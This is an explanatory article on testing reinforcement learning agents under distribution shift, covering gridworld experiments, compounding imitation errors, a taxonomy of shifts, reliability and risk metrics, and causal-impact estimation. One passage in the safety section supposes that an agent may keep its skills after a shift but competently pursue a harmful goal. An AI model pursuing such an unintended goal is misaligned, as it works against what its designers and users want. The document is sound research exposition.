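# Evaluating reinforcement learning agents under distribution shift

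## What is distribution shift for a trained agent?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Training usually takes place in a simulator, under conditions the designers choose. Distribution shift is a change in the process that generates the agent's interaction with its surroundings, relative to a reference condition such as training. For example, a camera may sit at a new angle, a floor may become slippery, or a new teammate may replace a familiar one. An agent that did very well in training can do badly after such a change, and its training results alone are not enough to predict this.

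### A robot crossing a grid

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small test worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In lava world, the agent has to reach a goal cell without stepping into a lake of lava, which it can get past by a "bridge".

The environment is the board and its rules. The state is the full situation at one moment, including where the robot and the lava are. The observation is the information the agent receives about the state. In lava world, it is a table of numbers giving the contents of every cell, so the agent observes the whole state, whereas a robot with a camera sees only part of the scene. At each step, the agent takes one action (left, right, up or down), and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is −1 for every step and +50 for entering the goal. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from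 its observations, in this case a neural network.

An episode is one run from reset to end, and in these worlds it lasts at most 100 steps. Its return is the sum of its rewards. A robot that reaches the goal on its tenth step has a return of 50 − 10 = 40, and one that pushes against a wall for all 100 steps has a return of −100.

Sources of randomness include the network's starting weights, the random moves the agent makes to explore during training, and any random features of the board at reset. A computer takes its random numbers from a generator, and one starting number, the seed, determines the whole sequence. The training seed determines the random numbers used in training, and the evaluation seed determines those used in testing. In *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a system for training simulated robots, the learning curves from five training runs on a hovering task coincided when all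 five used the same seed, while those from five runs with different seeds spread widely.

However, using the same random seed does not always give two agents the same conditions. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of two agents with networks of different sizes, where each agent shares a random number generator with its environment. The larger network uses more random numbers at the start, so the two agents then face different environments. Using separate seeds for the agent and the environment avoids this.

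Leike and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on one layout of lava world, then tested them with the bridge moved one cell up or down. The average return on the changed layouts was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The test is deliberately severe, since a moved bridge would not have been unusual to agents trained on many layouts. Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that would handle the change. An agent could sense the lava at every step and steer accordingly, or it could stay as far from the lava as the training layout allows, so that a small shift does no harm.

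In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) reran these worlds with four language models of the 2025 generation as agents. The models received the board as text and were not told the rules or the goal. Lava world was the hardest of the four robustness tasks. GPT-5-mini averaged about −34 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged −6.5, where the best possible score is roughly 40. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini wrongly concluded that it was level with the gap. These scores are weaker evidence about distribution shift than the 2017 scores, because the models never trained on the original board and so have no earlier score for comparison.

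### Why a wrong step costs more than a wrong label

A smeared lens can make an image classifier mislabel some pictures, but the wrong labels don't affect which pictures come next, whereas an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Suppose a fault makes the robot appear one row lower on the board than it really is. It walks until it appears to be level with the bridge, steps forward and lands in the lava. On open floor, the same fault leads the robot to a cell where it would not otherwise have stood, and it chooses its next move from there, again on a false reading. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models this with a policy that picks its action from a distorted state ν(s), while the environment moves on from the true state s.

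*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies this effect for agents that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose the policy errs with average probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. If errors had no after-effects, the agent would make an average of Tε errors in T steps. But a single error can take the agent into a situation absent from its training data, where it may err at every remaining step. Since an error can happen at any of the T steps and affect up to T steps, the expected extra cost can reach T²ε. For a 100-step episode with an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10, compared with 0.1 if errors had no after-effects.

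In some problems, the cost does grow with the square of T. In many tasks it grows more slowly, because the agent can undo its mistakes. If one wrong action adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the episode, and ε is the policy's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most uTε. On the open floor of the grid, a wrong step adds two moves, one out and one back, so u is about 2, but it is far larger next to the lava.

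The problem can be much worse in continuous control, where an action is a quantity such as a motor's torque. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when a smooth, deterministic policy learns only from demonstrations, its error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in the paper's simulations, and sufficiently varied demonstrations also limit the growth.

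None of these theorems applies directly to an agent that learns by acting in its environment. Such an agent trains on the situations its own actions create, including its mistakes, so it practices recovering from them. A distribution shift can put it in situations where that practice does not help, and its errors can then compound in the same way.

### Five places where a shift can enter

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts by the part of the interaction that changes. They start from a single step and its five quantities: the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. The joint distribution of the five assigns a probability to every combination of them. The chain rule of probability turns it into a product of five factors, in the order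 in which things happen, and two assumptions shorten the factors. The next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property), and the reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. The result is

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

where the upright bar means "given". A separate mechanism generates each factor, and a distribution shift is a change in at least one of the five mechanisms. The factor p(s) has a mechanism of its own only at reset, where it is the distribution of starting states. After that, every state is simply the next state of the step before.

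Wibowo and colleagues tried one shift of each kind on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. The rows below follow the order of the factors.

| Component | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The agent starts on the bottom side | The agent starts on the right side |
| Observation mechanism | The agent's local view is centred on its position | The view is displaced by one cell along both axes |
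| Policy implementation | The network's outputs keep their full precision | A rounding step coarsens the outputs before the choice of action |
| Transition dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move by one cell at every step |
| Reward mechanism | −0.0001 per move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1 per move, −1 for an obstacle, +1 for the target |

Policy implementation is the least obvious of the five. The network's parameters stay the same, but a change in the hardware or number format used to run it alters its actions. Ordinary learning, which changes the parameters, does not count as a shift.

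The change in the reward row can alter an agent's return without altering its behaviour. A frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change during the evaluation, normally receives no reward as input, so it behaves the same under a new reward rule. For example, a run that makes 40 moves and reaches the target without a collision has a return of almost exactly 10 under the old rule and 1 − 40 × 0.1 = −3 under the new one. Evaluators therefore need to know that the reward mechanism stayed the same before they interpret a fall in return as a fall in competence.

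A trained agent faces distribution shift when the rule that generates its interaction with the environment changes, regardless of how varied the results look. For example, obstacles that have always moved one cell per step produce a different scene at every moment without any shift. A shift occurs if they start moving randomly or two cells at a time.

How a shift is classified also depends on what the state includes. Wibowo and colleagues assign a repainted background to the initial state, moving lights to the transition dynamics and a moved camera to the observation mechanism. Motor noise also falls under transition dynamics, because it doesn't affect the policy's choice of action. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark, instead lists shifts in observations, actions, dynamics and rewards or costs, and adds delays in the control loop and "semantic"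 shifts, such as changes in appearance. Neither classification is definitive, and a test result is easier to interpret when it comes with a plain description of what was changed. Both groups agree that a policy that withstands one kind of shift may fail under another.

### A shift that leaves the observations unchanged

Some shifts can't be detected by watching the agent's inputs. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3, with a camera that shows the true side. The probability of starting on the left then drops to 0.3, and at the same time the camera image is mirrored, so that right looks like left. The camera still shows the robot starting on the left with probability 0.7.

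| True side and camera view | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Left, looks like left | 0.7 | 0 |
| Right, looks like right | 0.3 | 0 |
| Right, looks like left | 0 | 0.7 |
| Left, looks like right | 0 | 0.3 |

The camera shows "left" with probability 0.7 both before and after the change. Comparing only the starting images therefore reveals no difference, although every entry in the joint distribution has changed. If the task is to press a button on the robot's own side, a policy that did this perfectly in training will reach for the wrong side in every episode after the shift.

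The mirror may become detectable once the robot moves. The robot goes left while the picture drifts right, so a record of both actions and observations can reveal the mirror. Using such records to identify which component changed is harder, and Wibowo and colleagues leave it as an open problem. Experimenters who introduce the shift themselves don't have this problem because they know what they changed.

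### When the change comes, and whether the policy still learns

Two common terms describe when a change happens. In out-of-distribution testing, the test conditions differ from the training conditions, as when the agent trains with the bridge in one row and is tested with it in another. Non-stationarity means that conditions change during operation, so the comparison is between the periods before and after some moment. Any of the five components can change in either way. Wibowo and colleagues also allow for a combined case, in which test conditions differ from training and change again during the test.

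An agent that keeps updating its parameters may recover from a shift, so its evaluation must also measure how quickly and completely it recovers. Wibowo and colleagues propose a shift adaptation score for this. A frozen policy cannot update its parameters, but it may still adjust to some extent if it has a memory, because its actions can then depend on what has happened since the shift.

Most methods for measuring the effect of a shift test frozen policies. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, compare the procedure to a car crash test. They run trained agents for a number of episodes under familiar conditions and introduce the shift at the halfway point. Because the policy stays fixed, new learning cannot hide the shift's effect. However, the test does not measure how well the same agent would have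 recovered with further training.

### Distributional shift as a safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) names robustness to distributional shift as one of five practical research problems on accidents in machine learning. In its running example, a cleaning robot learns on factory floors that harsh cleaning materials work well, then causes damage by using them in an office. It might also meet an office pet, which it has never seen before, and try to wash it with soap. The paper calls for systems that often perform well under new conditions and can detect when they are performing badly. Detection matters because a system can fail without giving any sign of it. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, for instance, did very poorly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their mistakes.

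Leike and colleagues classify distributional shift as a problem of robustness rather than specification, meaning that the reward expresses what the designers want but the agent fails to obtain it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) focuses more on the possibility that a system keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue a harmful goal. A drop in return is not enough to distinguish these cases, since an agent may score badly either because it can no longer act competently or because it is competently pursuing a different goal.

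Amodei and colleagues also suggest treating distributional shift as a type of counterfactual, a question about what would have happened if the world had been different in a certain way. An experimenter can answer that question in a deterministic simulator by running a frozen policy twice with the same seeds, once with the shift and once without. This isn't possible for a robot working in a real office, because nobody can repeat the same afternoon.

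## What do average scores reveal and miss?

The most common summary of an agent's performance is its mean return, the sum of its returns over all test episodes divided by the number of episodes. It estimates how much reward the agent will collect per episode if conditions stay as they were during the test. It doesn't show how bad the worst episodes were or whether returns fell during the test.

Two agents with almost the same mean reward can also behave differently. In *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025) trained algorithms to time lockdowns and vaccination drives in a simulated epidemic. In one experiment, two algorithms had mean rewards of 2.87 and 2.85 during training. In test runs, 79% of the first algorithm's action sequences ended in the state the researchers considered best, compared with 35% for the second.

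### Averages over tasks and training runs

Researchers usually compare algorithms on a set of tasks, training several agents from scratch on each task with different random seeds. A run's score is typically its policy's mean return over many test episodes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an anecdote rather than an evaluation. With n independent runs whose scores have standard deviation s, the standard error of the mean is s/√n, so halving this error takes four times as many runs. Even five runs on each of some 50 Atari video games, a standard test for these algorithms, can take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

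In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) looked for score summaries that work with only three to ten runs per task. They first put all tasks on a common scale. On Atari games, for instance, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an average human scores 1.

The mean over tasks can depend heavily on a few of them. On the game James Bond, two algorithms had scores above 50 on this scale, which raised their means far above their typical performance. The median has the opposite weakness, since an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the tasks without any effect on it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. To calculate it, one pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Take these eight scores:

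0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 50

The mean of the eight scores is 6.7, although seven of them are no higher than 1. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores, is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.575.

A different set of training runs would give a different result, so the summary needs a confidence interval. A stratified bootstrap estimates one from the existing runs:

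1. For each task separately, draw N scores at random from its N runs, putting each score back after drawing it. Some runs will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the new collection.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To find out how much chance affects published comparisons, Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs from the results. Using the median, they needed 25 runs to establish that one algorithm was 25% better than another, and 100 runs to establish a 10% advantage. They needed far fewer with the interquartile mean. The algorithm DER may well be better than OTR, although the published medians had suggested the reverse.

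With ten runs per task, the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but with three runs they were too narrow. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, also warns that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow and don't guarantee the stated coverage.

A performance profile shows the whole set of scores instead of a single number. For every threshold τ, it gives the share of runs that score above τ:

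F(τ) = (1/M) Σₘ (1/N) Σₙ 1[xₘ,ₙ > τ]

Here M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, and xₘ,ₙ is the score of run n on task m. The bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. For the eight scores above, F(0.55) is 0.5, because four of them are higher than 0.55. If one algorithm's profile lies above another's everywhere, the first algorithm is better at every threshold, but profiles often cross. On the Atari games, the IQN algorithm had a larger share of scores above 2 than Rainbow did, but did worse at lower thresholds.

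All these tools assess whether new training runs would give similar results under the same test conditions. They also work on scores collected after a shift. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the interquartile mean with stratified bootstrap intervals for agents on modified Atari games. It first averages the variants of each game so that games with many variants don't count more.

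The interquartile mean can hide the failures that a robustness test is meant to find. Suppose eight runs all score 10 in training, and a shift makes two of them drop to 0. The mean falls to 7.5, but the interquartile mean is still 10 because it discards the lowest quarter of scores, which contains both failures.

### Spread, risk and drawdown

Measures of variability can reveal such failures. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, propose a set of them based on three quantities. The first is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

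IQR(X) = Q₇₅(X) − Q₂₅(X)

It measures the spread of the middle half of the results and ignores the extremes. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, covers the bad extreme. It is the average of the worst results, where α sets the fraction that counts as worst:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

VaR_α(X) is the α-quantile, which separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. In the eight-run example, the conditional value at risk for the worst quarter is 0.

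Drawdown also comes from finance. It is the difference between the performance R at time T and the highest performance up to then:

D_T = R_T − max_{t ≤ T} R_t

It is zero whenever performance is at a new peak and negative at all other times.

Chan and colleagues use some of these measures to track an algorithm during training and others to test a frozen policy. A rollout is one stretch of running the policy, such as an episode.

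| Stage | What they compare | Measure of spread | Measure of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Points in time within one training run | IQR of the changes in performance, within a moving window | CVaR of the changes, and CVaR of drawdown |
| During training | Different training runs | IQR across runs | CVaR of final performance across runs |
| After training | Rollouts of a frozen policy | IQR across rollouts | CVaR across rollouts |

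Larger scores tend to be more spread out, so Chan and colleagues divide the measures for a frozen policy by the policy's median performance. Otherwise, an agent that scores around 1,000 would almost always look less consistent than one that scores around 10.

One study tested five algorithms on simulated control tasks such as walking, with 30 training runs per algorithm and task and 30 rollouts of each resulting policy. SAC and TD3 had the best, and roughly equal, median performance. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training, but both ranked fairly low for reliability once the policies were frozen, so reliable training does not guarantee a consistent policy.

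Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used the risk measure for frozen policies in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They trained agents to defend simulated computer networks and counted how many machines an attacker controlled, so lower scores are better. In a simulated company network, agents trained with a simple reward for containing the attacker averaged 1.29 compromised machines per step, while agents trained with the simulator's standard, more elaborate reward averaged 1.41. In the worst 5% of cases, however, the figures were 3.11 for the simple reward and 2.02 for the standard one. A defender who cares most about avoiding a disaster might therefore prefer the agents with the worse average. In a second, more abstract simulator, the simple reward gave better results on both measures. Bates and colleagues recommend reporting risk alongside mean reward.

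### Three agents with the same average

Neither the interquartile range nor the conditional value at risk depends on the order of the results, which matters if a shift gets worse over time. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate the problem with a plot of three hypothetical agents whose average returns are all 10. The numbers below reproduce the pattern, and each is the mean return in one block of episodes.

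| Agent | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Agent 3 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Agent 3 is the best of the three at the start and the worst at the end. Applying the measures to the five blocks gives these results:

| Measure | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
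| Median | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Interquartile mean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| CVaR, worst 40% of blocks | 10 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Largest drawdown | 0 | −4 | −12 |

Each of the three averages is the same for all agents. The interquartile range and the conditional value at risk separate them, and so would a performance profile, since 80% of Agent 3's blocks score above 6, compared with 100% for the other two. A fourth agent that scored 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 would be improving, yet it would match Agent 3 on every measure except drawdown, which would be zero throughout.

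Chan and colleagues apply drawdown only to training, but the formula can also be applied to a frozen policy at test time if the result is interpreted carefully. An agent that scores 12, 8, 12, 8 and 10 has the same largest drawdown as Agent 2 but no steady decline. A large drop is also more likely to occur by chance in a longer test, so the agents being compared need the same number of blocks, all of the same length.

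Combining the five blocks into one average hides the decline, because the blocks come from different conditions. Averaging each block separately, as in the first table, shows it, but the figures alone can't establish whether the shift caused the decline.

### Measuring the loss under a shift

When researchers know which scores come from before a shift and which from after, they can compare the two directly. Relative degradation is the loss as a share of the score in the reference condition:

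relative degradation = (S_ref − S_shift) / S_ref

If the first block is the reference and the last is the shifted condition, it is 0% for Agent 1, 33% for Agent 2 and 75% for Agent 3.

A ratio like this can flatter an agent that was weak from the start. Wibowo and colleagues calculated it for agents that learned to drive from images in the simulator CARLA. The agents trained on a highway and then faced three levels of changed weather and lighting, as well as new road layouts. Three of the seven algorithms had these returns, with relative degradation in brackets:

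| Algorithm | Training | Easy weather | Medium weather | Hard weather | New roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 38 | 32 (17%) | 22 (43%) | 23 (40%) | 16 (58%) |
| PIE-G | 90 | 57 (37%) | 58 (36%) | 22 (76%) | 12 (87%) |
| SRM | 92 | 90 (3%) | 63 (32%) | 45 (51%) | 13 (86%) |

In easy weather, PIE-G had a return of 57, which is more than DrQ had even in training, but DrQ looks more robust because it lost 17% of its training return while PIE-G lost 37%. On the new roads, DrQ had both the smallest relative loss and the highest return, so relative loss is not always misleading when an agent has a low training return. The percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training returns off published graphs.

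Relative degradation also depends on where zero falls on the scale. A drop from 40 to 20 is a loss of 50%, but if every episode earned a fixed bonus of 60, the same drop would be from 100 to 80, or 20%. The ratio makes little sense when the reference score is close to zero or negative. In the driving tests, the DrQ-v2 algorithm had a return of −0.1 on the new roads, which counts as a loss of slightly more than 100%.

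A normalised score avoids using the agent's own performance as the yardstick. Chen and colleagues calculate it from two fixed reference returns for each task:

normalised score = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, R_min is −20.27, the return of a random policy, and R_max is 3,234.3, the return of an expert policy. A return of 1,607, halfway between them, gives a score of 50. These reference returns are the same for every algorithm and every shift, so a weak agent gets a low score both before and after the shift. However, R_max is set differently on different tasks. For a car-racing task, it is the return at which the task counts as solved, and for a lunar lander, it is the return of one particular trained agent. A score of 50 on one task is therefore not necessarily as good as a score of 50 on another.

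The worst-case score is the lowest mean score across a set of conditions. In theory, the set can include every condition within certain limits, but a test can cover only some of them. Across the four shifted conditions in the driving table, DrQ has the highest worst-case return (16, against 13 for SRM and 12 for PIE-G) but by far the lowest average return (about 23, against 53 and 37). If each condition gets only a few episodes, the mean scores are noisy, and the lowest of many noisy means tends to fall below the true worst case.

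The lowest mean score across test conditions differs from conditional value at risk, which averages the worst results within a given set of rollouts. An agent can have a good mean score in every condition and still fail badly in one episode out of twenty.

All of these figures depend on how strong a shift the testers chose. A severity curve shows this dependence by plotting the score against the strength of the shift. In one of the tests that Wibowo and colleagues analyse, a simulated robot hand performs tasks while the camera moves away from its training position. The algorithms SGQN and PIE-G had success rates of 73% and 71% with a small change in camera position, and 51% and 16% with a larger one. In a test with only the small change, they would have looked practically equal.

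Chen and colleagues tested frozen policies from 20 algorithms at four levels of shift severity. For gravity, the levels ranged from a 10% change in either direction to a 40% change. Fourteen of the algorithms included a method for making policies more robust, and these scored 10.3 points higher on average than the six standard ones at the mildest level. Scores fell in both groups as the shifts became stronger, and the lead shrank to 5.1 points at the most severe level.

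Severity levels for different kinds of shift are hard to compare. In another test by Chen and colleagues, a two-armed robot controlled by a large vision and language model had to insert a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest level tested, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance under altered gravity but only 33% when the camera image was blurred. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as blurring them but had almost no effect on performance, so the size of the change in the image doesn't explain which shifts do harm.

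### A crash test for agents

Fujimoto and colleagues, who presented their proposal at a 2023 workshop on machine learning and regulation, argue that the earlier reliability measures don't allow for a shift at test time. Chan and colleagues do measure how much a frozen policy's results vary between rollouts, but this variation is unlikely to predict the policy's performance after a large change in the environment.

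Fujimoto and colleagues model their protocol on car crash tests and on the safety ratings of organisations such as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which let buyers compare cars. They want to compare trained agents by how the agents' performance develops from episode to episode under specified shifts. An episode could be a day in the operation of a building's heating and cooling system, scored by energy use or customer satisfaction. Under the protocol, testers do ten runs by default, following Agarwal and colleagues, and report fully how they implemented each shift.

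The protocol has two branches, depending on whether the evaluator controls when the shift occurs. If not, as when an agent is already in use, the evaluator records its performance and forecasts the next 100 episodes with Holt's damped trend method, which extends the recent trend while gradually flattening it. Each forecast has a 99% prediction interval, and one algorithm counts as significantly better than another if its forecast is higher and the two intervals don't overlap. These forecasts estimate how agents will perform if the recent pattern continues, but they don't isolate the effect of the shift.

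An experimenter who controls when the shift occurs can use difference-in-differences to estimate how much the shift itself reduces performance. This method compares the change in performance in runs that receive the shift with the change in runs that continue without it. Adding up the estimated effect over all episodes after the shift gives its cumulative impact. The algorithm with the higher cumulative impact, usually meaning the smaller total loss in performance, is considered better under that shift.

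Like relative degradation, this rule can make a weak agent look better than it is. In the driving example, easy weather lowered DrQ's return by about 6 points per episode and PIE-G's by about 33. Over 50 episodes, the cumulative impact would be roughly −320 for DrQ and −1,650 for PIE-G, so the rule would rank DrQ first, although PIE-G's return in the changed weather was 57 and DrQ's was 32. The protocol also requires a plot of raw performance, which would show PIE-G's higher return.

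## How is the causal impact of a shift estimated?

The causal impact of a distribution shift is the difference between an agent's performance under the shift and the performance it would have had without the shift. A test under the shift measures only the former, so the performance without the shift has to come from a control run or a statistical prediction.

### Two potential outcomes

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, describes a framework that he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. A unit u is anything a treatment can act on, such as a pupil or a machine. Each unit has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u) if it receives the treatment, and Y_c(u) if it receives the control condition instead. The causal effect of the treatment on that unit is

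Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

The effect of a shift is always relative to an alternative. For example, the effect of fog on a driving agent depends on whether fog is compared with clear weather or light rain.

Holland's "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that nobody can observe the outcomes of both treatment and control on the same unit. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot spend the same year on the standard one. Holland describes two solutions, both of which depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The "scientific" solution is to assume that certain units or moments are interchangeable. For example, people who flick a light switch assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment earlier. The "statistical" solution is to estimate an average effect over many units instead of the effect on each one, ideally by assigning units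 to treatment or control at random.

The scientific solution is unusually convincing when the simulator can be reset. The unit is one frozen policy in one simulated world with one set of seeds, and a complete reset removes every trace of the first run before the second begins. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an agent in a deterministic simulator with fixed seeds will take the same actions and receive the same rewards each time. They base the fixed seed assumption on this, and under that assumption the control runs show what would have happened in the treatment runs without the shift.

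### Running the same agent twice

The experiment has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy of a trained agent and choose M evaluation seeds.
2. For each seed, run the agent for N episodes under familiar conditions. These are the control runs.
3. For each seed, run the agent again from the same starting point, but introduce the shift at time T. These are the treatment runs.
4. Record the return of every episode and, separately for each condition, average over the seeds:

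X(t) = (1/M) Σᵢ xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the return in episode t of the run with seed i.

Fujimoto and colleagues compare whole episodes because choosing a good moment within an episode requires detailed knowledge of the environment. An experimenter with that knowledge can save the simulator's state mid-episode and continue from it twice. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes Interphyre, a simulator of two-dimensional physics puzzles that works this way. One run continues unchanged and the other receives a perturbation, such as the removal of an object, so both have the same history up to the perturbation.

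The saved state has to include everything that can affect the future. Interphyre stores how long objects have been touching as well as their positions, since many of its puzzles count as solved only after sustained contact. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a training method that returns to earlier game states, also saves the random number generator's state and the buffers that hold recent frames in Atari games. Without the generator's state, two branches could differ by chance as well as because of the treatment.

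*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) checks for such errors before interpreting any results. A restored run must reproduce the original continuation when random perturbations are switched off. The study used saved states to find out when a struggling robot could still be helped, and compared 128,340 branches in all. In one set of 66 failed episodes, only 14 contained a moment from which the robot had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding if it simply carried on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also perform a scripted recovery movement. In some other conditions, the same movement made success less likely.

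Even a carefully matched comparison in simulation measures a shift's effect in the simulator, which may differ from its effect in the real world. For example, a simulated robot may lose little performance on a slippery floor because the simulator models friction badly. *CAMO* (2026), which runs paired simulations of groups of language-model agents, describes its findings as "simulator-specific causal evidence".

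### Difference-in-differences

In the notation of Fujimoto and colleagues, with G = 1 for treatment and G = 0 for control, the formula for difference-in-differences (DiD) is

DiD = {E[X(t > T) | G = 1] − E[X(t < T) | G = 1]} − {E[X(t > T) | G = 0] − E[X(t < T) | G = 0]}

where E stands for the average over the episodes in question. The formula leaves out time T itself. If the shift comes between episodes 50 and 51, setting T to 50.5 makes every episode count.

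Subtracting the change in the control runs removes the change that would have happened without the shift. Suppose a heating controller's return falls from 20 to 14 after a sensor develops a fault, but the simulated weather turns cold at the same time. In the control runs, which have the same weather and a working sensor, the return falls from 20 to 18. The estimated effect of the fault is (14 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −4. Comparing only the returns before and after the fault would give −6, which includes the two-point drop caused by the weather.

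DiD requires parallel trends, meaning that without the shift, performance would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Fujimoto and colleagues assume that a trained agent's performance would stay flat without the shift. This assumption makes the results easier to read, but DiD doesn't require it.

When the two groups use the same seeds in a deterministic simulator, their performance before the shift is identical. The two "before" terms cancel, leaving

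DiD = E[X(t > T) | G = 1] − E[X(t > T) | G = 0]

If the treatment and control runs have the same average return before the shift, the estimate is the difference in their average returns after it. Otherwise, the full formula is needed to subtract the initial gap. For example, if the treatment runs fall from 21 to 15 while the control runs stay at 20, the difference after the shift is −5, but the full formula gives −6. In an experiment with identical seeds, a gap before the shift is also a sign that something else differs between the runs.

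### Three plots of the same experiment

A single average doesn't show when the loss began or whether it faded, so Fujimoto and colleagues use three plots from *Inferring Causal Impact Using Bayesian Structural Time-Series Models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015), which presents a method developed at Google for measuring the effects of advertising campaigns. The first plot shows raw performance with and without the intervention. The pointwise plot shows the difference between the two at each time, and the cumulative plot adds up these differences from the start of the intervention.

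Suppose agent A runs for 100 episodes, and the shift begins after episode 50. Its return falls from 20 to 14, while the control stays at 20.

| Episode | Treatment | Control | Pointwise impact | Cumulative impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 14 | 20 | −6 | −6 |
| 60 | 14 | 20 | −6 | −60 |
| 75 | 14 | 20 | −6 | −150 |
| 100 | 14 | 20 | −6 | −300 |

In the raw plot, the two lines coincide for 50 episodes and then run six points apart. The pointwise plot drops to −6 and stays there, while the cumulative plot slopes down in a straight line to −300. The cumulative line falls as long as the agent keeps losing reward, and it gets steeper only if the loss per episode grows. It would flatten if the agent returned to its normal performance and rise only if the agent did better than the control.

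Smoothing can make a sudden drop look gradual. Fujimoto and colleagues plot raw performance as a rolling mean, which replaces each value with the average of recent ones. With a window of 25 episodes, agent A's line would still be at 17.6 ten episodes after the shift, even though its return dropped to 14 immediately.

Brodersen and colleagues point out that a cumulative sum makes sense only for quantities measured over an interval, such as clicks per day. Return per episode is such a quantity. Adding Monday's subscriber count to Tuesday's, however, would count most people twice, so for quantities like this one can plot the running average of the pointwise impact instead. For agent A, this average would be −6 throughout.

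The cumulative impact also depends on the length of the test. The same loss per episode would total −600 over 100 shifted episodes, so agents need to be compared over the same number of episodes after the shift.

### A smaller loss can go with a lower score

Now suppose agent B takes the same test. Its return falls from 12 to 10, while its control runs stay at 12.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
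| Return per episode without the shift | 20 | 12 |
| Return per episode under the shift | 14 | 10 |
| Impact per episode | −6 | −2 |
| Cumulative impact over 50 episodes | −300 | −100 |
| Total return over the 50 shifted episodes | 700 | 500 |

The ranking rule in the 2023 protocol favours the weaker agent, as in the driving example. It ranks agent B above agent A because −100 is higher than −300, even though agent A collects 200 more points in the shifted episodes.

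A simple equation connects the loss and the score:

return under the shift = return without the shift + impact

Agent A starts eight points ahead of agent B and loses four more points than B under the shift, so it remains four points ahead. The ranking rule counts A's extra loss but ignores its initial lead. The rule is guaranteed to match a ranking by score under the shift only when the agents score equally without it.

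The impact measures how much the shift lowers a particular agent's performance. This is useful, for instance, when deciding whether to repair a faulty sensor. The repair would add six points per episode with agent A but only two with agent B. The level of performance under the shift is more useful for choosing which agent to run while the fault lasts.

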